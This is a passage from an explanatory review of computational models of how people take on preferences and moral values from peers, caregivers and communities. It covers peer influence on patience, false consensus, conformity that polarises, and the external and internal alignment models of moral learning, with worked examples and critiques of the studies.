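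As a check, Moutoussis and colleagues fitted a version of the model in which a participant's taste could jump by any amount in any direction after the learning phase. They found strong evidence of such a jump in only 4.2% of participants.

The model has five parameters per person: a mean taste, an uncertainty, a reference-group spread and two kinds of noise. A full hierarchical model would have had to estimate about 3,700 parameters at once, too many for Markov chain Monte Carlo, so Moutoussis and colleagues fitted the model in stages. They first fitted each person separately, without informative priors. They used the results to estimate how each parameter was distributed across the sample, leaving out the few people whose estimates had not settled after two million steps. Then they fitted everyone again, including those people, with the estimated distributions as priors. This limits extreme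 estimates for people whose choices carry little information, although the last stage treats the estimated distributions as if they were known for certain.

The most important prediction was that unsure people would move further, and they did. The correlation between u and the size of the shift was 0.61 after allowing for σᵣ. People with a wider reference group moved less, with a correlation of −0.56, but this correlation is weak evidence because σᵣ is mostly an estimate of how far the person moved. Moutoussis and colleagues acknowledge that they have little independent evidence about σᵣ.

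The first figure is better but still flawed. Ideally u would come only from choices made before the peer appeared, but the full model estimates it from all three phases together. This seems to affect the estimates. Participants were assigned a more patient or less patient peer at random, so their uncertainty beforehand can't have depended on which one they got. Yet those with a more patient peer had slightly higher values of u.

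### Why younger people are easier to sway

Teenagers follow their peers more than adults do, and the usual explanation is that they badly want acceptance. In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021) tested another explanation, that teenagers are less sure what they like. They gave the same task to 784 people, 569 of whom came back about 18 months later. Because 738 of the 784 were the participants described above, the first-visit results are not an independent replication, though the second-visit data are new.

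Younger participants shifted further towards the peer, and individuals shifted less at the second visit than at the first. Preference uncertainty was also lower in older participants, and it fell between visits, most of all in those who were 17 or younger at the start. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect operates through another, preference uncertainty accounted for about 72% of the effect of age on the shift, and the remaining effect was not distinguishable from zero.

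The effect is small, however. Age had a correlation of −0.10 with the shift, which is 1% of the variation. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that the causation might also run the other way, with people becoming surer of their tastes because they grow less suggestible. The model also fitted younger participants less well. If a bored 15-year-old clicks carelessly, the model will count some of that carelessness as uncertainty about what he wants.

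Practice is a less likely explanation, because it should have had most of its effect by the second attempt. In a subgroup of 55 people who did the task three times, the shifts had hardly changed after six months but had clearly shrunk after eighteen.

Reiter and colleagues found no link between how far people moved in the task and how much they drank or smoked. However, the under-18s who moved furthest reported larger improvements in their friendships over the following 18 months. This association was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.20) and absent in adults, and the sample was fairly healthy and not drawn from the most deprived backgrounds. Still, it is some evidence that being easily influenced is not just a weakness.

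### A hidden best way to behave

In Moutoussis and colleagues' model, the learner thinks of her peer as the same sort of person as herself, without supposing that either of them is right. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (Devaine and Daunizeau, 2017) treats attitudes to risk, delay and effort as beliefs about the best policy for the world people live in, so these attitudes can be right or wrong. For example, how steeply people should discount the future depends on how often promised rewards fail to arrive, and people have only patchy evidence about that.

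Call the best policy η. Each person has an innate leaning and gets a noisy signal of η from experience. Her attitude is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

attitude = w × signal + (1 − w) × leaning

Here w = v/(v + s), where v is the variance of her innate prior and s is the variance of the noise in the signal.

Now she has to guess a stranger's attitude before seeing him choose anything. His signal is η plus some noise, and her best estimate of η is her own attitude. She knows nothing about his leaning, so she uses the average leaning in the population, G. Her guess is therefore

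expected attitude = w × her own attitude + (1 − w) × G

Suppose attitudes to effort run along a scale on which G is 0 and higher numbers mean lazier. If w is ½ and she is at 2, she expects the stranger to be at 1. If most people are near 0, she has overestimated how much they are like her. Psychologists call this tendency *false consensus*, and a common explanation is that people find it comforting to think others share their values. In this model, it's a sensible guess by someone whose best evidence about others is her own attitude.

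She then watches the stranger and finds that he is at 4. Part of his attitude comes from a signal she never received, so it is evidence about η. She has already allowed for 1 of the 4, and she moves in proportion to the rest:

change in her attitude = λ × (his attitude − the attitude she expected)

λ = 1/(1 + w + sΩ/v²)

Ω is the variance of innate leanings across the population. When Ω is large, λ is small, because his attitude may then reflect his innate leaning more than anything he has learned. With s, v and Ω all equal to 1, λ is 0.4, so she moves by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, from 2 to 3.2.

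As innate priors become vaguer, w approaches 1 and λ approaches ½. She expects the stranger to be exactly like her, and when he isn't, she moves halfway towards him, as two people with equally accurate thermometers should when their readings differ.

Away from that limit, the formula oddly predicts that a stranger at 2, who agrees with her completely, also moves her, to 2.4. She had expected his leaning to keep him at 1, so his agreement suggests that the best policy is further out than she thought. In Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment, however, people whose partner had the same attitude as theirs did not drift away from the average.

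False consensus also limits influence. A learner who strongly expects the stranger to resemble her attributes his more surprising choices to carelessness, and so underestimates how different he is. In simulations, influence was therefore greatest at moderate levels of false consensus.

It is debatable whether any of this is a change in taste. If there is a best discount rate and the learner has revised her estimate of it, she looks more like the fruit seller who switches to apples because oranges don't sell. But the fruit seller can give her reason, while only 19% of Devaine and Daunizeau's participants were aware that their attitudes had changed.

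### The experiment with artificial partners

Devaine and Daunizeau had 56 adults make 120 choices, 40 each about delay, effort and risk. For delay, participants chose between a small payment in 3 days and a larger one up to a year away. For effort, they chose between squeezing a grip at 10% of their maximum force for a small payment and squeezing harder for a larger one. For risk, they chose between a 90% chance of a small win and a lower chance of a bigger win. They then predicted the choices of a "previous participant", who was really a program, and afterwards faced their original 120 choices again.

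The partner shared the participant's attitude toward one of the costs, had a different attitude toward another, and shared the participant's attitude toward the third but chose erratically. The partner chose the low-cost option half the time in all three cases, so a participant who merely picked up a habit of choosing the low-cost or high-cost option would have picked up the same habit in each.

Participants clearly showed false consensus. At first they predicted a similar partner better than a different one, but the gap had closed by the end. Their own attitudes accounted for 29% to 38% of the variation in their initial expectations of the partner, depending on the cost.

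Influence was weaker. The gap between participants' own attitudes and those they had come to attribute to their partners accounted for 10% of the variation in attitude change for delay, 6% for effort and 27% for risk. In a comparison of four models, the one with both false consensus and influence best described an estimated 58% of people, and the one with false consensus alone best described another 27%. The predicted peak at intermediate levels of false consensus appeared only after Devaine and Daunizeau adjusted for age and gender, and they don't regard it as established.

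People may use their own preferences as a guide even when they aren't learning about another person. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), 31 people learned which snack another person had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Another 30 did the same task but thought they were learning arbitrary correct answers. Both groups made more mistakes when the right answer was the snack they liked less, and still did after hundreds of trials. But the group who knew about the other person did better the first time they saw each pair, apparently because they drew on what most people like (90% of participants bid more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits).

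### Other explanations for the shift

Chance alone can look like influence. People whose first choices happened to be unusually impatient will probably look more patient the second time, whatever they see in between. In Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment, a partner who differed from the participant was always closer to the middle of the group, so this drift would look like learning from the partner. How far participants moved with a similar partner shows how large the drift is. Participants who began with a low aversion to costs moved more with a different partner than with a similar one. Those who began with a high aversion moved about as much with either, so for them the experiment doesn't separate influence from drift. Moutoussis and colleagues made a third of their peers more extreme than the participant in the same direction, so that drift would carry the participant away from the peer.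 The great majority of participants moved towards the peer, so drift can't explain all of the movement.

*Priming* is another possible explanation. Someone who has just pressed the button for "£5 today" thirty times on behalf of an impatient peer may go on pressing it for herself. Reiter and colleagues describe a control for this in the study that introduced this use of the task, *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2015). Participants saw equivalent choices and pressed the same buttons without any mention of an agent with preferences, and their own preferences did not change.

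In a second control, participants who learned about a computer agent's preferences over time shifted their own as much as those who learned about a person. A computer can't be pleased, so the effect doesn't require a wish to please the peer. By contrast, people in Mahmoodi and colleagues' dot experiment returned favours only to partners they thought were human. The computer result is also hard to explain on Moutoussis and colleagues' account, because it isn't clear why a program's impatience should be evidence about a teenager's own, unless people include in their reference group almost anything that seems to have preferences.

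Participants may also want to please the experimenter. Telling them that there are no right answers and paying them according to their own choices should reduce this but not rule it out.

A simple learning-rate rule is the hardest rival to dismiss. It moves the learner a fixed fraction of the way towards the peer:

new k = kₛ + r × (kₒ − kₛ)

The precision-weighted average has this form, with r = σₛ²/(σₛ² + σₒ² + 2σᵣ²), which was 0.44 for the unsure learner and 0.07 for the surer one. Some value of r will always match one learner's encounter with one peer, so a single encounter can't distinguish the two rules. Their implications differ across people and situations. Hofmans and van den Bos (2022) point out in *Social learning across adolescence* that the classic learning-rate rule does not account for how sure the learner is. The Bayesian rule requires r to rise with her uncertainty. The evidence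 for this relationship is the correlation between inconsistent choices and larger shifts, which has the weaknesses described above.

Devaine and Daunizeau concede that an ad hoc learning rule could reproduce the influence effect almost trivially, and they did not test their account against one. They argue that such a rule wouldn't explain why people are influenced at all, or why influence should be related to false consensus. This argument would be more persuasive if their data showed a stronger link between influence and false consensus. In the snack experiment, Tarantola and colleagues found that simple learning-rate versions of their models did about as well as the Bayesian ones.

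### Conformity that polarises

Averaging with a peer brings people closer together only if the peer is somewhere between them. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, gave 369 people a series of choices about money for themselves and a stranger. They could keep a standard split of 100 points for themselves and 50 for the stranger, or accept fewer points in order to raise or lower the stranger's share. The utility function has the same form as the boy's with his cake:

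V = own points + tan(α) × other's points

The angle α is positive for people who will pay to help others and negative for people who will pay to harm them. Three quarters of the participants had positive angles, averaging 20°. The rest averaged −22°.

Halfway through, most participants learned to predict an agent who was on their own side but far more extreme, at about 45° or −45°. Some thought the agent was a computer following a set criterion, some a previous participant, and some the majority of a group. Participants shifted towards the agent by 4° with the computer, 6° with the individual and 5° with the group, while the angle of a baseline group who observed nobody did not change. If a helper starts at 20°, a shift of 5° means that she values a stranger's point at 0.47 of her own instead of 0.36. Both helpers and harmers became more extreme, so the two sides ended up further apart. This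 might not have happened if participants had also observed agents from the opposite side, which Panizza and colleagues did not test.

A learner who averages her taste with the peer's would also polarise in this design. Panizza and colleagues, who had preregistered their main tests, looked for other evidence of what was driving the results. About 17% of participants often chose to help and also often chose to harm, which the researchers took as a sign that they were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. With these participants excluded, the group that had watched the computer no longer differed clearly from the baseline, while the groups that had watched people still did.

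If the remaining participants had been learning their own preferences, they should have become more consistent after watching people than after watching a computer or nobody. But they became more consistent in every condition, including the baseline, and most comparisons between conditions favoured no difference. Panizza and colleagues conclude that people were probably not learning what they liked.

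The researchers favor an explanation based on norms. When participants rated how appropriate each choice was, helpers approved of helping and harmers approved of harming, and the ratings were much the same whether participants had watched a human or a computer. Participants' views of the norm had therefore apparently not changed, and the researchers suggest that they had learned how strictly other people follow it. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination, without directly measuring how strict participants thought others were, and they call that part of the analysis exploratory.

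The case against preference learning is also weaker than it looks. In the worked example above, the unsure learner's variance falls from 1 to 0.56, but the surer learner's falls only from 0.09 to 0.084. If most people already have a fairly good idea of how generous they are, the extra consistency would be hard to separate from the effects of practice. Like Moutoussis and colleagues before them, Panizza and colleagues also found that a model with a varying taste fitted better than softmax.

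They don't claim that their conclusion extends to risk or delay, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Most people have heard since childhood that they should share, but have heard much less about whether to take £5 now or £10 next month. Norms may still have some influence on choices about delay, since participants in the discounting task moved somewhat further towards patient peers than impatient ones, and Moutoussis and colleagues mention a stigma against impatience as one possible reason. The pattern may depend on age. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* reports that impulsive others swayed older adults more than young ones.

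### When people resist, and how long a shift lasts

In the precision-weighted average, a learner can resist a peer's influence only by being sure of her own taste or by regarding him as too different to be relevant. The weight on his taste is never below zero, so his choices can't move her taste away from his. The model therefore can't explain a teenager who stops liking a band because her parents have started to like it.

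*Deciding When to Align* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025) proposes a model in which resisting a peer's influence is partly a decision. People have an automatic impulse to close the gap between themselves and others, and a learning rate determines how much of the gap they close. The learning rate rises when the other person seems more confident than they are and falls when they feel more confident themselves, which is close to precision weighting. But it also depends on what people stand to gain from agreeing in a given situation, including acceptance by the group, and they can suppress the impulse when agreeing would harm them. As evidence that people can suppress it, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory cite patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex, who imitate others to an exaggerated degree.

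Their proposal is theoretical and includes no new experiment. It might help explain the 27% of Devaine and Daunizeau's participants who used themselves as a guide to the partner but did not become more like him. Precision weighting could explain these people only if each was already sure or saw the partner as irrelevant. A direct test would measure confidence before the peer appears and vary what people stand to gain by agreeing.

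Little is known about how long the shifts last. In all the experiments above that found a shift, people made their second set of choices soon after learning about the other person. Devaine and Daunizeau say that their model doesn't specify how long the change should last, and that they can't tell a passing adjustment from an enduring one. Reiter and colleagues retested the same people after 18 months, but they measured how far people shifted toward a new peer, not whether the first shift had lasted. That would require comparing each person's discount rate at the end of the first visit with their rate at the start of the second. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret in teenagers, who tend to become more patient as they grow up.

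## Acquiring moral values from caregivers and a community

The participants in the discounting experiments already had some degree of patience when they met the peer. A four-year-old, by contrast, may have no settled idea of how much a cousin's welfare should count against a stranger's, and the idea she forms will depend on where she grows up. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies treat hiring one's brother as corruption and others treat it as a duty. Their model describes how a child could come to share the values of the people around her because she cares about those people, rather than because their choices are evidence about her own taste.

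### A utility function with other people in it

An agent who cares only about herself has a utility equal to her own welfare, R. An agent i who also cares about others has the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σ αᵢⱼRⱼ

where the sum covers every other person j. Here γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about other people in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much she cares about j in particular. The boy with the cake fits this form. With γ and α both at 0.5, his utility is 0.5 × own cake + 0.25 × guest's cake, which ranks his options exactly as own cake + 0.5 × guest's cake did.

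A separate α for every acquaintance would not tell her how to treat somebody she has never met. The model therefore builds α from *moral principles*, each of which is a relationship that gives one person a reason to care about another:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wₚfₚ(i, j)

For each principle p, fₚ is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 otherwise, and wₚ is the weight i gives to p. The term φ is an *attachment*, a feeling for j that the principles don't account for.

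| Principle | Whom it covers | Does the learner know who they are? |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Oneself (the weight equals 1 − γ) | Yes |
| Kin | Relatives | Yes |
| In-group | People who share a group that matters locally, such as a religion or nationality | Yes |
| All people | Everybody | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people one cooperates with, such as friends and neighbours | No, she has to infer it |
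| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | No, she has to infer it |

Suppose a woman's tastes give a weight of 0.6 to kin, 0.3 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people, leaving the other principles aside. Her sister belongs to all three groups, so the woman values her at 1.0. She values a neighbour from her in-group at 0.4 and a foreigner at 0.1. If she can help only the neighbour or the foreigner, she will help the neighbour unless the foreigner would gain more than four times as much.

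### Inferring the weights

A child sees people's choices but not their weights. Suppose she sees this woman give 10 units of welfare to the neighbour when she could have given 20 to the foreigner. Unless the woman made a mistake, 10 × (in-group weight + all-people weight) is more than 20 × all-people weight, so she puts more weight on her in-group than on people in general. But the neighbour may also be a friend, in which case direct reciprocity could explain the choice. To tell the two explanations apart, the child would have to see how the woman treats other neighbours.

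The model is hierarchical, like the visitor's generalisation from five tea drinkers to a sixth. It draws each person's weights from a normal distribution centred on their group's average, then rescales them to be positive and sum to one.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on an artificial society of 20 agents in two equal groups, where each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an agent could give up some welfare so that another agent gained more. In others, it chose which of two agents would receive a benefit. The program drew new amounts each time, so no decision recurred. The agents followed the softmax rule with β = 5. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, and its relatives and other members of its group made the great majority of them.

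The learner soon worked out the weights of its relatives and its in-group, and which agents belonged to the cooperative community. It identified direct reciprocity more slowly and with more mistakes, because these relationships were rare. It remained unsure about the values of the other group, whose decisions it seldom saw. Its estimates improved with more observations, but the paper presents them as shaded grids without an error rate for each sample size, so it is hard to say how accurate they were after 500 decisions, an average of only 25 per agent. From these decisions the learner had to estimate 120 weights as well as the hidden relationships. Without principles it would have had to estimate 380 separate values of α, and none of them would have applied to a newcomer.

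The artificial agents made choices using the same rules the learner assumed, so the simulation shows that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions are true of people.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that hierarchical models of moral values are useful. It uses choices from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model puts weights on features such as being young, being old or being a doctor. The researchers fitted it to samples of 4 to 128 respondents, using eight answers from each person to predict the next five. The hierarchical model predicted better than three simpler ones, and it improved as the sample grew. A model that treated every respondent separately did not improve, because it made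 no use of other people's answers. In a separate American sample, people took longer over the dilemmas where the model was less certain what they would choose. These results suggest that the hierarchical structure describes how moral values vary between people. They don't show whether a child uses it to learn about her neighbours, or whether she would adopt what she learned.

### Taking on the values of people one cares about

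Once the learner has inferred other people's weights, she has to set her own. In *external alignment*, she moves her values towards those of the people she values. She does this by choosing weights that maximise

−Σ αᵢ × Σ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

The outer sum runs over people i and the inner sum over principles p. αᵢ is how much she currently values person i, and wᵢₚ is that person's weight on principle p. Any difference between her weights and another person's adds a penalty, which is larger the more she values that person.

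To find the best weight on one principle, set the slope to zero, which gives Σ αᵢ(wₚ − wᵢₚ) = 0. Solving for wₚ gives

wₚ = Σ αᵢwᵢₚ / Σ αᵢ

This is an average of other people's weights, weighted by how much the learner cares about each person. The average of a learner's taste and a peer's has the same form, but is weighted by how sure she is. The program uses its single best estimate of each person's weights, so someone whose values the learner can only guess at influences her as much as an equally valued person whose values she knows well.

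For example, a girl might start with no principles, only an attachment of 1 to her caregiver. Her caregiver weights kin at 0.6, in-group at 0.3 and all people at 0.1. Three other members of her in-group each weight them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Adopting new weights changes how much the girl values people, so she has to repeat the step.

1. The caregiver is the only person she values, so the average is just the caregiver's weights, and she copies them.
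2. These weights now give her reasons to value other people. The caregiver is worth 1 for the attachment plus 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 for the principles, or 2.0. Each of the others is worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Her new weight on kin is (2.0 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.4)/(2.0 + 3 × 0.4) = 1.68/3.2 = 0.525. The same calculation gives 0.375 for in-group and 0.1 for all people.
3. With more weight on her in-group, she values each of the three at 0.475, and they pull her a little further.

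| | Kin | In-group | All people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Each of the three others | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Girl after step 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Girl after step 2 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| Girl after many steps | 0.516 | 0.384 | 0.1 |

The example leaves out the self principle and both kinds of reciprocity. It also assumes that she has inferred everyone's weights correctly, and the attachment of 1 is arbitrary. With an attachment of 10, her weight on kin would settle at about 0.58, close to her caregiver's, and with an attachment of 0.1 it would settle at about 0.48. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each of their 20 agents a learner to bring up. Strongly attached learners copied their caregivers, while weakly attached ones ended up near the average of their group.

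The number of other people matters too, because the formula adds up everyone's influence. If the girl had a hundred such neighbours instead of three, she would settle at about 0.41 on kin, and her caregiver would hardly matter. This effect is not obvious in a society of only 20 agents.

In a further simulation, learners also had feelings for a moral exemplar, who put high weights on indirect reciprocity and all people. Learners with moderate feelings for the exemplar mixed the exemplar's values with their caregivers', while those with strong feelings mostly adopted the exemplar's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a charismatic dictator could narrow people's values in the same way.

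The formula also allows a learner to move away from the values of someone she dislikes, as when a teenager stops liking a band because her parents like it. Suppose the girl values her caregiver at 2.0 and an enemy at −0.5, and that the caregiver weights kin at 0.6 and the enemy at 0.3. Her own weight on kin becomes (1.2 − 0.15)/1.5 = 0.7, which is further from the enemy's weight than her caregiver's is. The paper does not explore this case.

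### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

If a girl values only people who care mainly about their own kind, averaging their weights will leave her with the same narrow values. *Internal alignment* can give her values that nobody around her holds. It changes her general values to fit her feelings for particular people, by choosing the weights that maximise

−Σ [αᵢ − Σ wₚfₚ]²

Here αᵢ is how much she currently values person i, including any value that comes from attachment. The inner sum is how much she would value that person based on the new principles alone.

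Suppose the girl has her caregiver's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and knows four foreigners. She befriends one of them and forms an attachment of 1, so she now values the friend at 1.1 and the other three at 0.1 each. Only the "all people" principle covers foreigners, and the weight that best fits the four values is their average, (1.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.35. She still values her neighbours at 0.4, so her in-group weight falls to 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. The value she places on the other three foreigners rises from 0.1 to 0.35, even though she has not befriended them, and the value she places on her neighbours does not change.

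This calculation covers only one step and leaves out her attachment to her caregiver. If she repeated the step on its own, the weight on all people would keep rising, because she would always value the friend at 1 more than her principles imply. In the paper's simulations of several generations, the two kinds of alignment operate together, so other people's values limit the change.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain the two kinds of alignment by contrasting two kinds of love. Loving a saint leads to external alignment. For example, a prejudiced white person inspired by Martin Luther King Jr. can adopt King's impartial values. Loving a sinner leads to internal alignment. The sinner's values presumably conflict with those of everyone else the learner cares about, so she has nothing to copy, but she can still find a principle that covers the sinner. Their example is Huckleberry Finn's growing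 bond with Jim, a runaway slave. Jim is kind in the novel, however, so Huck might equally be copying his values, and the two processes could be hard to separate outside a simulation.

In the simulations, a sinner is a member of the other group who is also outside the cooperative community. The results depended on who the learner came to love or hate:

| New feeling for | Love (attachment of 1), starting from narrow values | Hatred (attachment of −1), starting from impartial values |
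|---|---|---|
| A member of the in-group | Weight moves from kin to in-group | Values narrow to kin and direct reciprocity |
| A cooperative member of the other group | Weight moves to indirect reciprocity | In-group gains at the expense of all people |
| A sinner | Weight moves to all people | Weight moves away from all people |

Hatred narrows values through the same calculation. If the girl had begun with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and come to hate one of the four foreigners, her weight on all people would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.35 and her in-group weight would have risen from 0.2 to 0.45. In the hatred simulations, everyone else had impartial values, so the learner could not have copied narrow values from them.

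The formula for external alignment also applies to sinners, however. If an agent is attached to a thief, his values will influence hers just as a caregiver's would. This caused no trouble in the simulation because the sinner had the same narrow values as everyone else. But the model cannot represent loving someone while hating the wrong he does.

People can deal with a mismatch in other ways. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. He may revise his principles, but he may also expand his in-group to include his child, or come to love the child less. Some people never notice the inconsistency, and others tolerate it. The simulations include only revising one's principles or not responding at all.

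### What experiments with children and adults show

The paper's tests are all simulations without human participants, so evidence about whether people adopt values in this way has to come from elsewhere.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite *Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017) when they introduce external alignment. But *Moral alchemy* tests a different idea, that trivial things can become morally important because a loved one cares about them. Pogs, the collectable discs of the 1990s, don't matter morally, but a parent who snaps one in front of a child who adores them has done something wrong, whether or not the parent comes to value Pogs.

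In the first experiment, 214 adults rated how strongly they endorsed statements on 21 subjects, from dress to harming others. They then rated how strongly someone else would endorse similar statements, with half thinking of a person they loved and half of an acquaintance. Finally, they rated how wrong most people would consider it to disregard a third set of statements. On subjects that the other person cared about more than the participant did, the average wrongness rating was 61.0 out of 100 with a loved one in mind and 57.4 with an acquaintance. There was no clear difference on the remaining subjects. In a second experiment, participants rated where most people would place each belief on a scale from conventions to morals, and there was a difference of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.15 to 4.77).

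These effects are small, as Magid and Schulz say, and less certain than they look. The first analysis treated about 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person supplied around ten of them. Participants also reported what their loved ones valued, so someone who believes most people care about neatness may have assumed that his wife does too. The most important limitation for external alignment is that the final question was about other people's opinions. Magid and Schulz don't expect people to adopt a loved one's view, and they did not measure participants' own views a second time. They leave the study of children to future research.

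There is better evidence that children resemble their parents. *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* (Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues, 2019) tested 56 German children aged three to six. The children heard stories in which a rolling ball threatened to hurt someone. In one, a character could save five children by diverting the ball towards a single child. The participants' mothers answered the same questions on paper several months later. Across five dilemmas, mothers and children agreed 71.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% when the researchers paired them at random. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* (Kim, Decety and colleagues, 2021) recorded the brain activity of 47 preschoolers and found that their brain responses to other people's misdeeds were linked to their parents' moral values.

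Both findings are correlations. A mother and child share genes and a neighbourhood, so they might agree even if neither had influenced the other. If the children were gradually taking on their mothers' values, older children should perhaps have agreed with their mothers more often, but Dworazik and colleagues found no such trend (a correlation of 0.05). With 56 pairs and a narrow range of ages, they could easily have missed one. The dilemmas are also about when it is acceptable to hurt one person to protect others, so they do not measure how children weight relatives against strangers.

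Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite other studies that provide more direct evidence about the weights. Young children already favour some people over others, but they don't balance these considerations as their culture does until later in childhood, which suggests that they have to learn the balance.

Experiments have also changed children's moral judgments. In Rottman et al. (2017), 7-year-olds heard adults talk about unfamiliar actions that seemed to harm nobody. The children were more likely to call the actions wrong after hearing about an adult's disgust or anger, but not after being made to feel disgusted themselves. Hearing a principle had a stronger effect, and the new beliefs lasted. The children often didn't realise where their judgments had come from. Rottman et al. (2020) studied how children think goods should be shared, which is closer to the subject of the model. Storybooks and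 adults' testimony had strong, lasting effects on the children's existing preferences if the lesson was easy to apply to their own lives. Appeals to emotion worked no better than reasons.

These experiments compared kinds of message, but external alignment also makes predictions about speakers. It predicts that a child's values will move further towards those of an adult she is attached to than towards those of an equally credible stranger, and that she will apply that adult's principles to people neither of them has met. A good test would vary the child's attachment to the adult and show her only the adult's choices, so that she had to infer the principles herself.

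It would also have to check her views in private. *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior* describes earlier research in which 3-year-olds often went along with other children who had called hitting a friend acceptable. It also describes an experiment in which Asian-American 3- and 4-year-olds conformed more when the experimenter was beside them. Some of these 3- and 4-year-olds were probably trying to avoid disapproval, like the boy who shares his cake only when his mother is watching.

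There is less evidence for internal alignment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite a study in which unexpected kindness from a member of another group produced a brain signal like the one that follows a failed prediction. They suggest that such a signal could prompt people to revise their principles, but the model's predictions about particular friendships and hatreds remain untested.

### What the learner has from the start

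In the model, the learner starts with all six principles, including kinship and reciprocity, and only sets their weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that this leaves the origin of the principles open. They mention innate understanding, evolution, and people working out what they would agree to if they bargained as possibilities.

Kleiman-Weiner makes a more detailed proposal about reciprocity in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, which describes simulations of evolution in which no two interactions are the same. A fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, applies only to the game it was written for. Agents that inferred their partners' motives, and preferred to cooperate with others who did the same, could cooperate in any game. They also beat the fixed strategies in the repeated games those strategies were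 designed for. This might explain why people care about reciprocity, but the evidence again comes from simulation, and it does not explain why people care about strangers.

Experience may also contribute to the principles themselves. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which infants aged 12 to 15 months expected fair sharing more strongly if they had a sibling. Having to share toys may teach a child something about fairness before she can adopt other people's views of it.

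Some built-in structure seems unavoidable, because a learner with no principles would learn slowly and generalise badly. But a learner with a short list of principles can't represent values that the list leaves out. This list omits merit and effort, so the learner could not adopt the view that whoever baked the cake should get the larger piece. The weights also don't change with a person's role, though a mother who rightly favours her own child at home should treat all the children equally when she supervises a school trip. The model takes welfare itself as given, so the girl can learn from her caregiver whose welfare matters, but not that music or hard work is worth caring about.

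Her wish to match the people she values doesn't change either. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this wish a *meta-value*, a preference about which values to have. The modeller has to supply it from the start, as economists do with tastes.

A more practical problem is that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't model how attachments form, though they list love, empathy, contact and stories among the sources. They set φ by hand, and the results depend heavily on it. For example, the girl's weight on kin changed substantially when her attachment went from 0.1 to 10. If researchers could choose φ freely for a real family, they could explain almost anything after the fact. Whether a daughter took after her mother or the neighbours, they could attribute it to a stronger or weaker attachment to her mother. To rule this out, they would have to measure the attachment separately, before looking at whose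 values the child had adopted.

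## How preferences spread or persist across generations

A child who adopts her caregiver's values may later become a caregiver herself. What she passes on depends on how she learned, so a small feature of individual learning can have a large effect on a group after several generations.

### Copying, exemplars and new friendships

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran their model of moral learning over many generations. Each new group of learners saw some of the previous generation's decisions, inferred the weights behind them and set their own. The next generation then observed these learners as adults.

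If learners only copy the people they value (external alignment), their values tend to average out. Suppose half of the adults in a society give foreigners a weight of 0.1 and half give them 0.5. Each child adopts the average of her caregiver's weight and the society's mean of 0.3. The children's weights are then 0.2 or 0.4, and the grandchildren's are 0.25 or 0.35. The gap halves each generation, and nobody ever gives foreigners a weight above 0.5. Copying alone therefore can't explain how a group comes to value people whom few of its ancestors valued. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of attitudes to same-sex marriage, which have shifted within a generation or so.

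To start a change in values, the researchers introduced a moral exemplar with impartial values into a simulated society that cared mainly about kin and in-group. Values shifted immediately, and they shifted more when the exemplar influenced 75% of the agents than when it influenced 25%. Later generations kept the new values but did not move further in that direction, and the researchers note that the shift may eventually be lost. Values kept changing only when the exemplar also influenced agents born later, as saints influence later generations through stories about them.

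New friendships can also start a change in a society's values, because people may revise their general values to fit their feelings for a particular person (internal alignment). These simulations had no exemplar. In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When they formed these attachments at random, about half were to members of the other group. At 5%, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society switched completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial values were dominant after three generations.

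Agents who formed attachments mostly with people they already dealt with rarely befriended outsiders. In that case, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake narrow ones, even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, there was little or no change at any of the three levels, so in the model, friendships across groups change a society only if people draw general conclusions from them.

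The jump between 5% and 15% suggests a threshold, probably because, when only a few agents have changed, averaging pulls them back towards everyone else. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, since they correspond to one, three and five agents if each generation had 20 members, like the society in the earlier simulations.

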